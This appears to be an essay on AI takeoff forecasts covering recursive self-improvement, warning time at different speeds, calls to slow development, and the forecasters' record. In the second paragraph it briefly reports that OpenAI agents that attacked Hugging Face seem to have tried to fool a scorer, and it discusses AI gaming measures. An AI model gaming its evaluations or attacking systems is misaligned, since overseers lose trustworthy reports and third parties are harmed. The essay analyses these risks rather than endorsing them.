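Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and he answers readers who doubt it in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One reader, Cindy Wu, argues that AI can improve quickly only at what people can measure, and that turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can't game is most of the work. Patel replies that AI research has many good measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also funded a study that found that better data had improved the first stage of training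 more than better model designs had. Filtering text and generating new text produced most of the gains from better data, and AI researchers already do both without expertise in other fields.

That is a reasonable answer to the claim that only people outside AI can supply the data. Wu's point about gaming is harder to answer, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to fool a scorer. A company that let AI pursue its own test scores could get fast progress on the tests but much slower progress on what the company wanted.

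### What these speeds would mean for detection

The people in these debates mention very different speeds. In the worked example, people have 48 months of warning at the ordinary pace and need six to respond:

| Speed mentioned | Multiple of the ordinary pace | Warning time | After a six-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel: the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 in one year | about 6 | 8 months | 2 months to spare |
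| Christiano: ten years of progress in one | 10 | about 5 months | about 1 month too late |
| The September paper: a year of progress in weeks (here, four) | 13 | under 4 months | over 2 months too late |
| Erdil's definition of a software-only explosion | 20 | about 2 months | about 4 months too late |

*Patel expects his figure. Christiano and the September paper describe possibilities, and Erdil considers his case unlikely.*

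These forecasters agree more about direction than about whether anyone would have time to respond. Patel is confident that superintelligence is coming soon, but the takeoff speed he expects would leave enough time in the example. Erdil expects a slower future than Patel does, but he sees up to a 20 percent chance of an explosion that would leave far too little time.

### Speed as a choice

In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that no one deliberately slows AI development substantially, and Christiano's one-in-three estimate depends on the same condition. The AI Futures Project made the condition explicit only in August, after finding that its members hadn't been clear about it. Its forecasts are now about how fast AI could advance if only technical limits mattered.

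Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60 percent without a slowdown, and there is a 30 percent chance of a slowdown that would delay it past 2027. The overall chance is 42 percent. Quoting the 60 percent as a prediction of what will happen leaves out people's ability to prevent it.

Some AI companies have said they want to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace progress, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. According to Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026), more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open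 letter on pacing, and Ezra Klein called in the *New York Times* for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law to ban superintelligence, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*.

A few weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic's head of public policy argued that a company "can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this has little reason to slow down alone, and METR found that Anthropic was still advancing at about twice its old rate in October.

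Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. The September paper suggests a speed limit on the growth of capabilities instead. In the worked example, a limit of eight times the ordinary pace would leave exactly enough time for a six-month response. Enforcing the limit would require outsiders to measure the pace promptly, which they couldn't do at Anthropic in 2026 without the company's cooperation.

### The forecasters' record

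*AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred, but some of its predictions were too low. It predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and the best model scored 74.5 percent. It predicted $18 billion of annual revenue for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion. In a separate survey, forecasters also overestimated the score on the software test, and underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

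The forecasting record is worst on how much AI speeds up AI research, the quantity that matters most for a takeoff. In August, the AI Futures Project judged that this speedup was further behind *AI 2027* than most of its other measures, partly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Three months later, it judged the speedup to be five months ahead of the scenario. The real speedup probably didn't change that much in three months, so at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

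Other forecasters have also underestimated progress. Christiano says his clearest mistake was expecting it to be slower. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* admits a similar error about programming tasks whose results are easy to check. It reports an earlier expectation that AI could handle such tasks at about four times the length it managed on METR's tests, and a later estimate of around 20 times. But on the real research tasks that Naam examined, AI could reliably do only much shorter ones than METR's tests implied, which suggests the opposite error. Both findings can be true if AI is improving much faster at some tasks than at others.

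Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 may soon prove too early. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that the prediction was unlikely to come true. In November 2026, people still made the most important contributions to training Anthropic's models.

All this evidence is about dates and intermediate measures. Nobody has a record of forecasting how long a takeoff lasts, because none has happened.

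thezvi's *AI #194* argues that if 2027 passes quietly, the people who expected a takeoff should lose some credibility but not all of it, as critics will probably claim, because even a good forecaster's events come later than the median prediction half the time. For instance, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. If Kokotajlo puts the chance at 50 percent and Erdil puts it at 20 percent, reaching 2029 without such AI would favour Erdil by only 1.6 to 1 (80 ÷ 50), while its arrival before then would favour Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1 (50 ÷ 20).
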